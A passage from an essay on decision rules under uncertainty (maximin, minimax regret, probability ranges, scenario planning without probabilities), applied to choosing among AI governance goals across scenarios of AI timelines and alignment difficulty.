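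These studies' figures show that different rules often agree when one option is better in most scenarios. None of the studies compared AI policy goals, so the figures can't show how often one of audits, caps and public research is better than the others in most scenarios.

### How a choice made by one rule fares under another

A disagreement between two rules matters little if the option each one chooses also does well by the other. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, measured this for a seller who must set a price without knowing how much buyers are willing to pay.

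They applied maximin and minimax regret to the seller's expected revenue and compared them with a third rule, the maximin ratio. This rule measures her revenue as a percentage of the best revenue available to someone who knew the buyers, and maximizes the lowest possible percentage. The seller may choose her price at random from a range.

In one version of the problem, the seller knows only the average amount buyers would pay and an upper limit. The table shows the worst result across the cases tested, as a percentage of the best result achievable under each column's rule. For example, the 58% means that the smallest achievable maximum regret is 58% of the maximum regret the seller risks.

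| Rule used to set the price | Judged by maximin | Judged by minimax regret | Judged by maximin ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | 100% | 58% | 75% |
| Minimax regret | 45% | 100% | 44% |
| Maximin ratio | 68% | 93% | 100% |

The loss from choosing the wrong rule can therefore be large. But Anunrojwong and colleagues found a way of pricing that achieves at least 92% on all three rules at once when the seller knows the average. The guarantee falls to 61% if she knows the median instead, and to 58% if she knows only an upper and a lower limit. These figures are still well above what any of the three rules guarantees by itself.

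The same calculation works for the running table. For each rule, a goal's score is its result as a percentage of the best result any goal achieves under that rule. The pass count uses a threshold of 50.

| Policy goal | Equal weights | Maximin | Minimax regret | Pass count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audits of developers | 86% | 29% | 90% | 100% |
| Cap on large training runs | 82% | 57% | 100% | 67% |
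| Public alignment research | 100% | 14% | 82% | 67% |
| Security of model weights | 70% | 100% | 82% | 0% |

The cap's lowest percentage, 57%, is higher than any other goal's, so a government that can't settle on a rule has some reason to choose it as a compromise. Security is the riskiest choice for such a government because it fails completely by the pass count.

Percentages, however, are meaningful only if a score of zero is, which none of the four rules requires. If every score and the threshold rose by 100 points, all four rules would still pick the same winners. But the low scores would be much closer to each other in percentage terms, and audits would become the best compromise, with a lowest figure of 81%. The percentages are meaningful in the running table because zero there means that achieving the goal makes no difference, but they would not be meaningful on a scale from 1 to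 5.

Dividing effort between goals gives a better compromise. The division that did well under minimax regret put 20% into audits, 50% into the cap and 30% into research. If results are proportional to effort, its average score is 48.5 (88% of the best any division could achieve), its lowest score is 33.5 (89%) and its largest regret is 26.5 (98%). A government could therefore adopt it without first choosing between equal weights, maximin and minimax regret.

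A supporter of the pass count would still object, because the mixture reaches 50 in only two cells, while audits reach it in three. The earlier doubt about whether half the effort produces half a cap also matters, because the cap supplies 30 of the mixture's 33.5 points in short/hard.

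## Whether attaching probabilities defeats the purpose of scenario analysis

Many scenario planners would refuse to state how likely each cell is, even though doing so seems an easy way to avoid the conflict between Milnor's demands. They think a scenario with a probability attached is just another forecast.

### The planners who did without probabilities

Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces this view to Herman Kahn, who used scenarios at RAND in the 1950s to show the US Air Force how a nuclear war with the Soviet Union might come about. Kahn offered these invented sequences of events as possibilities to plan with, not as predictions, so he had no use for probabilities.

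Two company planners then adapted the idea for business. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric gave rough probabilities to its four scenarios for the American consumer market, while Pierre Wack's team at the oil company Shell gave none to its two scenarios for the oil market. Wilson later joined the research firm SRI International and came to favor Wack's approach. Peter Schwartz, who had learned the method at SRI and Shell, co-founded the consultancy Global Business Network (GBN) in 1988, and most practitioners have since learned from his book.

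Wack thought companies relied far too much on financial forecasts that extrapolated from past trends. A scenario with a probability attached would look like another such forecast, and managers would prepare for the most likely one and forget the rest. A colleague remembered him calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

The running table shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a forecaster puts short timelines at 60% and hard alignment at 40%, and treats the two as independent. The most likely cell is then short/easy, at 36%. A minister who plans only for that cell will choose audits, which score highest there. But research has a higher expected value (50 against 48.4), and there is a 64% chance that the true cell is one of the other three.

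The minister is the one making the mistake here. Expected value uses every cell, and an unlikely scenario can still decide the result if the goals' scores in it are far enough apart. But a planner who knows her readers will focus on the largest probability has good reason to withhold the probabilities, at least until those readers have thought about each scenario.

The planners at Shell, SRI and GBN also had a more practical objection. Their teams could usually agree on which scenarios were plausible but rarely on how likely each one was, so requiring probabilities could divide people who would later have to carry out the plan together.

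Millett had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, most of which used probabilities, and he doubted that leaving them out makes people treat scenarios equally. In his experience, teams and executives come to favour the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the company's culture and hopes. Assigning probabilities forces them to consider likely scenarios they would rather dismiss, to explain their judgements so that colleagues can criticise those judgements, and to separate what they expect from what they want.

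A team at the Battelle research institute used probabilities to build its scenarios. The team listed up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes, and gave every outcome a starting probability. Experts then judged how much each outcome would raise or lower the chance of every other. A computer program adjusted the probabilities to reflect these judgments and counted how often each combination of outcomes came up. For an AI grid, a method like this would at least make experts say whether short timelines make hard alignment more likely, which separate forecasts of timelines and alignment difficulty would not show.

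His evidence is his own experience, and he ran a company that did this kind of work. But he recommends probabilities only when a team has enough time and money, understands that they are judgements to revise as evidence arrives, and works for managers who know their limits. Otherwise he would leave people to the methods of Shell and GBN. A team could also write and discuss its scenarios without numbers, then add probabilities only when it has to choose.

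In a post for Convergence Analysis, Katzke argues that a strategy would ideally work in every scenario, but most work in some and fail in others, and then "we will have to decide which subset of scenarios is more likely". That is a little too strong, since maximin and minimax regret both give an answer without any judgment about likelihood. But someone who uses them must accept that a scenario they think very unlikely can determine the choice.

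### A story and a cell

Shell's planners had another reason for avoiding probabilities, which doesn't depend on how managers behave. According to *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, by Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, they avoided them because probabilities assume a complete list of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for a future nobody thought of. Derbyshire and colleagues believe that the distant future is full of such possibilities, and that scenario planning is useful mainly because it can take them into account.

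This objection works well against stories. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), a paper on how to design and use scenarios, gives the example of an energy scenario that fixes the price of electricity at every point in time. The real price will almost certainly not follow that path exactly, so giving the path a probability would be nearly meaningless. Three or four such paths would still leave out nearly everything that could happen.

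A cell is different because it covers a range of futures. Short/hard includes every future in which AGI arrives before some date, such as 2037, and alignment is hard. A story set in that cell might say that an American company builds AGI in 2031, that thieves copy its weights, and that talks on a treaty collapse. If the cell has a probability of 35% and the story adds five such details, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, the story's probability is about 1%, although the details may well make it feel more likely than the cell alone.

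Many scenario studies add a narrative to each cell, as the post for Convergence Analysis notes. The analyst can assign a probability to the cell and treat the narrative as one illustration of it. Readers misread that probability if they take a 35% chance of the short/hard cell as a 35% chance that the treaty talks in its narrative collapse.

An example from Derbyshire and colleagues shows how close stories and ranges can be. A company that mines metals for electric car batteries wants to know what it will be worth in five years. Its planners decide that yearly sales of electric cars could plausibly be anywhere from 20 million to 100 million, and the Bank of England's interest rate anywhere from −2% to 15%. They pair the extremes to make four combinations and write a story for each. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that the planners are unsure whether sales will end up nearer 20 million or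 nearer 100 million, since nobody expects sales of exactly 20 million.

That question has only two answers, below or above 60 million, and one must be true even if sales fall outside the range the planners thought plausible. Each answer could therefore have a probability. The same is true of the running table, provided that "long timelines" includes the possibility that AGI never arrives.

Unimagined futures are still a problem, however, though now for the scores rather than the list of cells. The audits' score of 55 in long/hard has to stand for every future in that cell, including those in which something nobody foresaw makes audits useless. *The Scenario Culture* mentions another solution, adding a "something else" scenario with its own probability, but an analyst can't score four policy goals in a future she can't describe. The paper also warns that ranges such as "high" and "low" prices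 are hard to turn into numbers for a model. The analyst has the same difficulty when she scores a cell, because she has to decide which of its futures are typical.

Derbyshire and colleagues would still avoid probabilities, because a probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. They borrow an example from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, in which a woman considers bets on three tennis matches. She knows a lot about the players in the first match and judges them evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She might give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, and yet be willing to bet only on the first.

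Their alternative is "evidential weight", an idea the economist John Maynard Keynes developed in 1921, which concerns how much relevant evidence a person has. They suggest using it to choose the two axes of a grid, by picking the important factors about which the team has the least evidence. That is sensible, and alignment difficulty would surely qualify, but it can't settle which goal a government should pursue once the grid is finished. A range of probabilities can do more, because it distinguishes a well-informed 50% from an ignorant one. The woman might give exactly 50% for the first match and a range of 10% to 90% for the second.

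### Emissions pathways without probabilities

The best-known scenarios without probabilities come from climate research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments, has used a set called the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). Each describes how much extra energy greenhouse gases would trap in the atmosphere up to 2100. They range from RCP2.6, which requires very ambitious cuts in emissions, to RCP8.5, which assumes no policies to reduce emissions and has them growing throughout the century.

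The IPCC attaches no probabilities to these pathways. *The Scenario Culture* suggests two explanations. One is that nobody can predict political and social behaviour so far ahead. The other is that the governments the IPCC works for can change which pathway comes true. If RCP8.5 alarms them enough to cut emissions, it becomes less likely because the IPCC described it. A published probability could likewise become wrong because people acted on it.

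Forecasts of AI could affect what they predict in the same way, since a government that believes AGI is three years away might impose a cap that delays it. The usual remedy, which the AI Futures Project uses, is to forecast what would happen without new policy. This is harder for alignment. A reader of an essay on AI risk pointed out that companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions, so it isn't clear what a future without any safety effort would look like.

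The IPCC says how likely a finding is, but not how likely a pathway is. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how it reports uncertainty with five levels of confidence and a ten-point scale of likelihood, on which each term stands for a range of probabilities. There is a reasonable case for treating findings and pathways differently, because how the climate responds to a given amount of carbon dioxide is a question for scientists, while the amount that people emit is partly up to the governments reading the report.

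But anyone who has to prepare for climate change needs some idea of which pathway to expect. In 2019, the Bank of England was planning to make businesses test themselves against several climate scenarios, including "business as usual", in which emissions are not significantly reduced, and one in which Britain becomes carbon neutral by 2050. A company with a limited budget must decide how much to spend on preparing for each. Without probabilities, it may well judge the scenarios by their names, and "business as usual" sounds like the future to expect unless something changes. The company would then be treating that scenario as the most likely one without anyone having had to defend that judgment.

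Calling scenarios equally plausible still implies a judgement about their likelihood. In 2014, a manager at National Grid said that the company applied no probabilities to its energy scenarios and liked to believe that each was "equally plausible". *The Scenario Culture* points out that this arguably endorses the view that none is more likely than the others. An AI analyst who labels one scenario "the default" or another "the extreme case" also implies a judgement about likelihood, and should be ready to say roughly how likely she thinks each scenario is.

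### Doubts about AI probabilities in particular

Some people accept probabilities in general but not for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They say that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

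She can't count similar past events, as car insurers do, because nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. She also can't calculate the probability from a reliable theory, because none exists for technological progress or for the loss of control over an AI system. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. She can only offer her own judgement and ask people to trust it.

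Those judgements differ widely. In the forecasting tournament where experts and generalist forecasters failed to reach agreement, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The generalists' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%, so she greatly exaggerates the rarest dangers. They calculate that showing she is worse than a forecaster without this habit would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and around a trillion under another. The difference between 1% and one in a million matters a great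 deal when the outcome is extinction, because even a 1% chance could seem to justify stopping AI development.

These are good objections to putting great weight on a tiny probability of extinction, but they apply less well to a grid of timelines and alignment difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because such events are neither unique nor rare and forecasters can build a record on them, though they object to how the milestones are defined. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

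The probability of hard alignment is more open to this objection. There are no similar past events and no accepted theory from which to estimate it, just as they say of extinction. But few people would put it at one in a million, so the difficulty of scoring very rare events hardly matters here. Whether it is 30% or 70% is still largely a matter of judgement, and a government that relied on such a figure would struggle to justify it to someone who disagreed.

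Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates of the risk and are useful even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that governments should also check that a policy is useful if the risk is high. The reply seems right, because a ministry that judged goals only by how they do when alignment is easy would in effect give hard alignment a probability of zero, even if it distrusted probabilities.

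Both versions of the test are too weak to distinguish between the four goals in the running table, because all four help in every cell. Looking for a policy that suits a range of estimates is more promising, but the analyst has to specify the range and what counts as suiting it.

### Probabilities that nobody states

A critic could say that decision rules without stated probabilities still rely on hidden ones. If so, the choice is whether to let other people examine those probabilities.

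The charge clearly holds for the pass count, which gives the same ranking as an expected value that weights every cell equally. Mogensen and Thorstad find a better reply for the version of the rule that counts sets of probabilities than for the one that counts cells.

Asking whether a goal does well under "most" of a range of probabilities seems to run into the same trouble one level up. To say "most" of the range from 40% to 80%, the analyst has to measure parts of it, and a measure that adds up to 100% looks like a probability about probabilities. Leonard Savage's objection is that the analyst could then average the range, as in the case for a best guess, and return to a single number, here 60%.

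Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this assumes one of the figures in the range is the right one. Many philosophers who favour ranges deny this. They hold that when the evidence is thin, even a perfectly rational person would have no exact probability, and the whole range is the correct opinion. If so, there is nothing to average, and the size of any part of the range doesn't measure how likely that part is to contain the truth.

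They aren't sure how convincing this is. Supporters of Robust Decision Making often say that probabilities are "unknown", which suggests that correct probabilities exist and people have failed to find them. And counting may appeal to us only because we implicitly treat the size of each part as a probability.

The reply doesn't help someone who counts cells, because exactly one cell describes the true future. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that in such cases it is harder to evade the charge of bringing in probabilities "via the back door".

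The simplest response is to state the probabilities openly. A goal's chance of being good enough is the total probability of the cells it passes in. At a threshold of 50, audits pass everywhere except short/hard, so their chance is 100% minus the probability of that cell. Research passes only in the two long cells, where audits also pass, so it cannot have a better chance than audits. The cap has a better chance than audits only if short/hard is more likely than the two easy cells combined. Assuming equal weights was therefore fairly harmless here, though nobody could have known that from the pass counts alone.

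Maximin does not rely on hidden probabilities of this kind, because it selects security, which no set of probabilities would make the sole option with the highest expected value. When the government can divide its effort, maximin selects a mixture of audits and the cap, which ties for the highest expected value if short/easy has a probability of 5/9 and short/hard has 4/9. But those probabilities come entirely from the scores. They imply that AGI is certain to arrive soon, and a person can use maximin without believing that.

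Minimax regret also doesn't implicitly assume a set of probabilities. It chose the cap from the original list, but chose audits once the voluntary code was added. Under fixed probabilities, adding the code can't change whether the cap has a higher expected value than audits, so no single forecast could explain both choices unless the cap and audits tied exactly.

A weaker form of the charge applies to both rules, because leaving a scenario off the grid is itself a judgement about probability. *The Scenario Culture* raises the question of how an analyst could use that information better. Maximin and minimax regret treat every cell on the grid the same, however likely it is, so the only probability judgement they allow is whether to include a scenario. This is an advantage for an analyst who can't say more than that, but if she thinks short/hard is possible but quite unlikely, the rules discard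 most of what she believes about its likelihood.

### Keeping a range of probabilities

A range allows her to say more than yes or no without naming an exact figure. Suppose a government's advisers agree that the probability of short timelines lies somewhere from 40% to 80%. To keep the example simple, they put hard alignment at 50% and treat the two factors as independent. Each goal then has a range of expected values:

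| Policy goal | Short timelines at 40% | At 60% | At 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audits of developers | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Cap on large training runs | 46 | 44 | 42 |
| Public alignment research | 61.5 | 48.5 | 35.5 |
| Security of model weights | 39 | 38.5 | 38 |

Philosophers sometimes picture a range like this as a committee whose members each hold one exact probability. The members agree on the scores but disagree about how likely short timelines are, and a decision rule has to specify how the committee decides.

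The most cautious common rule is maximin over expected values, which Mogensen and Thorstad call MaxMinEU. It finds each goal's lowest expected value across the range of probabilities and chooses the goal whose lowest value is highest. Here it chooses the cap, whose lowest expected value is 42. Plain maximin chose security, but the cap's score of 20 in the short/easy cell matters less once the advisers agree that no single cell is certain.

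The Liberal rule permits any goal that at least one member of the committee would rank first. Members whose probability is below the break-even point of about 68% rank research first, and those above it rank the cap first, so the rule permits both. Audits come close, but no member ranks them first, and every member ranks security last or nearly last.

The Maximal rule rejects a goal only if some single rival has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. It permits research, the cap and audits. Research beats audits only up to about 69%, and the cap beats audits only above about 67%, so at least one of them is always ahead of audits, but no single rival is ahead across the whole range. Even this lenient rule rejects security, because the cap beats it at every probability in the range.

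A Conservative rule would permit only a goal that every member ranks first. No goal meets that standard here, and one rarely would in a real disagreement.

The Liberal and Maximal rules identify which goals remain defensible, but a government that can pursue only one still needs a way to choose. Mogensen and Thorstad think both rules give individual members too much power, because one supporter can keep a goal on the list even if everyone else thinks it would be a disaster. They make a similar complaint about MaxMinEU, which ranks each goal by the most pessimistic member's estimate and ignores moderate opinion.

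In this example, all four goals do worse on average when timelines are short, so each goal's expected value is lowest when the probability of short timelines is 80%, the top of the advisers' range. MaxMinEU therefore chooses the same goal as expected value does at 80%. If the range had ended at 65%, MaxMinEU would have chosen research. The advisers no longer have to agree on one exact probability, but they do have to agree on the top of the range, and the choice still changes at 68%.

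The rule can also be much more cautious than it looks. Suppose the advisers don't know the probability of hard alignment either, and let it range from 30% to 70%. The lowest expected values are now 31.6 for audits, 34.4 for the cap, 30.5 for research and 37.2 for security, so MaxMinEU selects security.

| Probability of hard alignment | MaxMinEU selects | Liberal rule permits | Maximal rule permits |
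| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Cap | Research, cap | Research, cap, audits |
| 30% to 70% | Security | Research, cap, audits | All four |

In the second row, MaxMinEU selects the one goal that no member of the committee ranks first. A committee may reasonably settle on a goal that every member can accept even if none prefers it, but this is the same caution that weakened the case for plain maximin. If the range included every possible probability, MaxMinEU would become plain maximin, because for each goal some member would be certain of its worst cell. As before, dividing effort evenly between audits and the cap would do better than security, with a lowest expected value of 40.6, if effort can be divided that way.

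Other cautious rules give different answers from MaxMinEU even when they use the same range. With the probability of hard alignment back at 50%, the regret version of the rule selects research, which is never more than 6.5 points behind the best option. The cap is 15.5 points behind when the probability of short timelines is 40%. An analyst who replaces exact probabilities with a range must therefore still choose between worst cases and regrets.

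The committee could also vote by Starr's criterion, which counts how often each goal ranks first. His original version assumes complete ignorance of the probabilities, so it gives equal weight to every possible way of spreading 100% over the cells and measures the share of these assignments under which each goal has the highest expected value. In the running table, research wins because it is best under about 60% of the assignments, compared with 24% for the cap, 16% for audits and none for security.

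Starr thought this was better than giving every cell an equal probability, which relies on one particular assignment. But his own method explicitly treats every assignment as equally probable. Mogensen and Thorstad quote him describing the chance that "a randomly drawn" assignment will favour a given strategy. Savage's objection therefore applies, because the average of all possible assignments puts 25% on each of the four cells, which is the equal weighting Starr wanted to improve on. His criterion also depends on how the analyst divides the grid, just as equal weights do.

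Starr's method works better with a range that people have argued for. Between 40% and 80%, research is best over about 70% of the range and the cap is best over the rest. But the method counts a narrow win as much as a large one, so the result doesn't reflect research's 15.5-point lead over the cap at the bottom of the range or its 6.5-point deficit at the top.

Ranking goals by the share of the probability range over which they are good enough runs into the threshold problem again, because changing the threshold can reverse the ranking. If an expected value of 42 is good enough, the cap meets the standard across the whole range, audits across 80% of it and research across 75%. If the standard is 45, research meets it across about 63% of the range, audits across half and the cap across a quarter.

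### Letting probabilities come last

In all of these rules, the advisers settle on their range before they see which goal it favours. They could also "proceed backwards", as Robalino and Lempert (2000) put it in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, and ask which probabilities would make a decision-maker prefer one policy to another.

This is the study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies used earlier to illustrate Robust Decision Making. Its model had more than 40 parameters, many of which nobody could estimate well. Robalino and Lempert threw out combinations of parameter values that failed to reproduce the energy market of 1995 or that made new technology spread implausibly fast. They assigned no probabilities to the remaining 1,611, under which yearly emissions in the 21st century ranged from about one billion tons to more than 30 billion.

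The tax they tested began at $100 a ton and normally rose by 5% a year. The subsidy, for low-emission technology, stopped once the technology had half the market, or after 15 years if it still had less than a fifth. They judged the tax, the subsidy and the two combined by the size of the world economy up to 2045.

Subsidies alone were never a good response. The tax alone did best in what Robalino and Lempert called the classical case, in which energy users have similar preferences and gain little from each other's experience or from falling costs. In other cases, combining the tax with subsidies usually did better, because the subsidy encouraged a few early users whose experience then helped everyone else.

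Robalino and Lempert introduced probabilities only after this, in a map showing which policy did better at different probabilities of a classical economy and of low climate damage. Readers could find their own estimates on the map and see which policy those estimates supported. A reader who thought there was about a one-in-three chance that early users brought large benefits to others had enough reason to prefer the combined strategy. Finally, Robalino and Lempert searched roughly 5,000 more combinations for cases that would overturn the result. They found a few in which the tax alone did better, mostly where energy users learned little or nothing from each other.

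Some probabilities are built into the map. Robalino and Lempert sorted economies into six grades, from fully classical to not classical at all. The reader chooses a probability for the fully classical grade, and they divided the rest equally among the other five. For climate damage, the reader likewise chooses a probability for the low level, and the rest is split equally between the two higher ones. A different division would move the border between the strategies. Robalino and Lempert also admitted that parts of their scale were hard to match to anything in the real economy, so a minister might not know which probability to look up.

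The running table is easier to map because its two factors are things that people already argue about. If they are independent, these are the goals with the highest expected value:

| | Hard alignment 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short timelines 20% | Research | Research | Research | Research |
| Short timelines 40% | Research | Research | Research | Research |
| Short timelines 60% | Audits | Research | Cap | Cap |
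| Short timelines 80% | Audits | Audits | Cap | Cap |

This order of work addresses much of Wack's concern. Nobody sees which scenario is most likely while writing the scenarios or scoring the goals, so there is no favourite to plan around. It also addresses some of the doubts about AI forecasts, since people only have to say which part of the map their probabilities fall in. If advisers all put short timelines at 40% or lower and hard alignment anywhere from 20% to 80%, they can choose research without agreeing on how hard alignment is. If they put short timelines at 60%, the same disagreement about alignment could lead them to any of three goals, although the cap beats research by less than a point when hard alignment is also at 60%.
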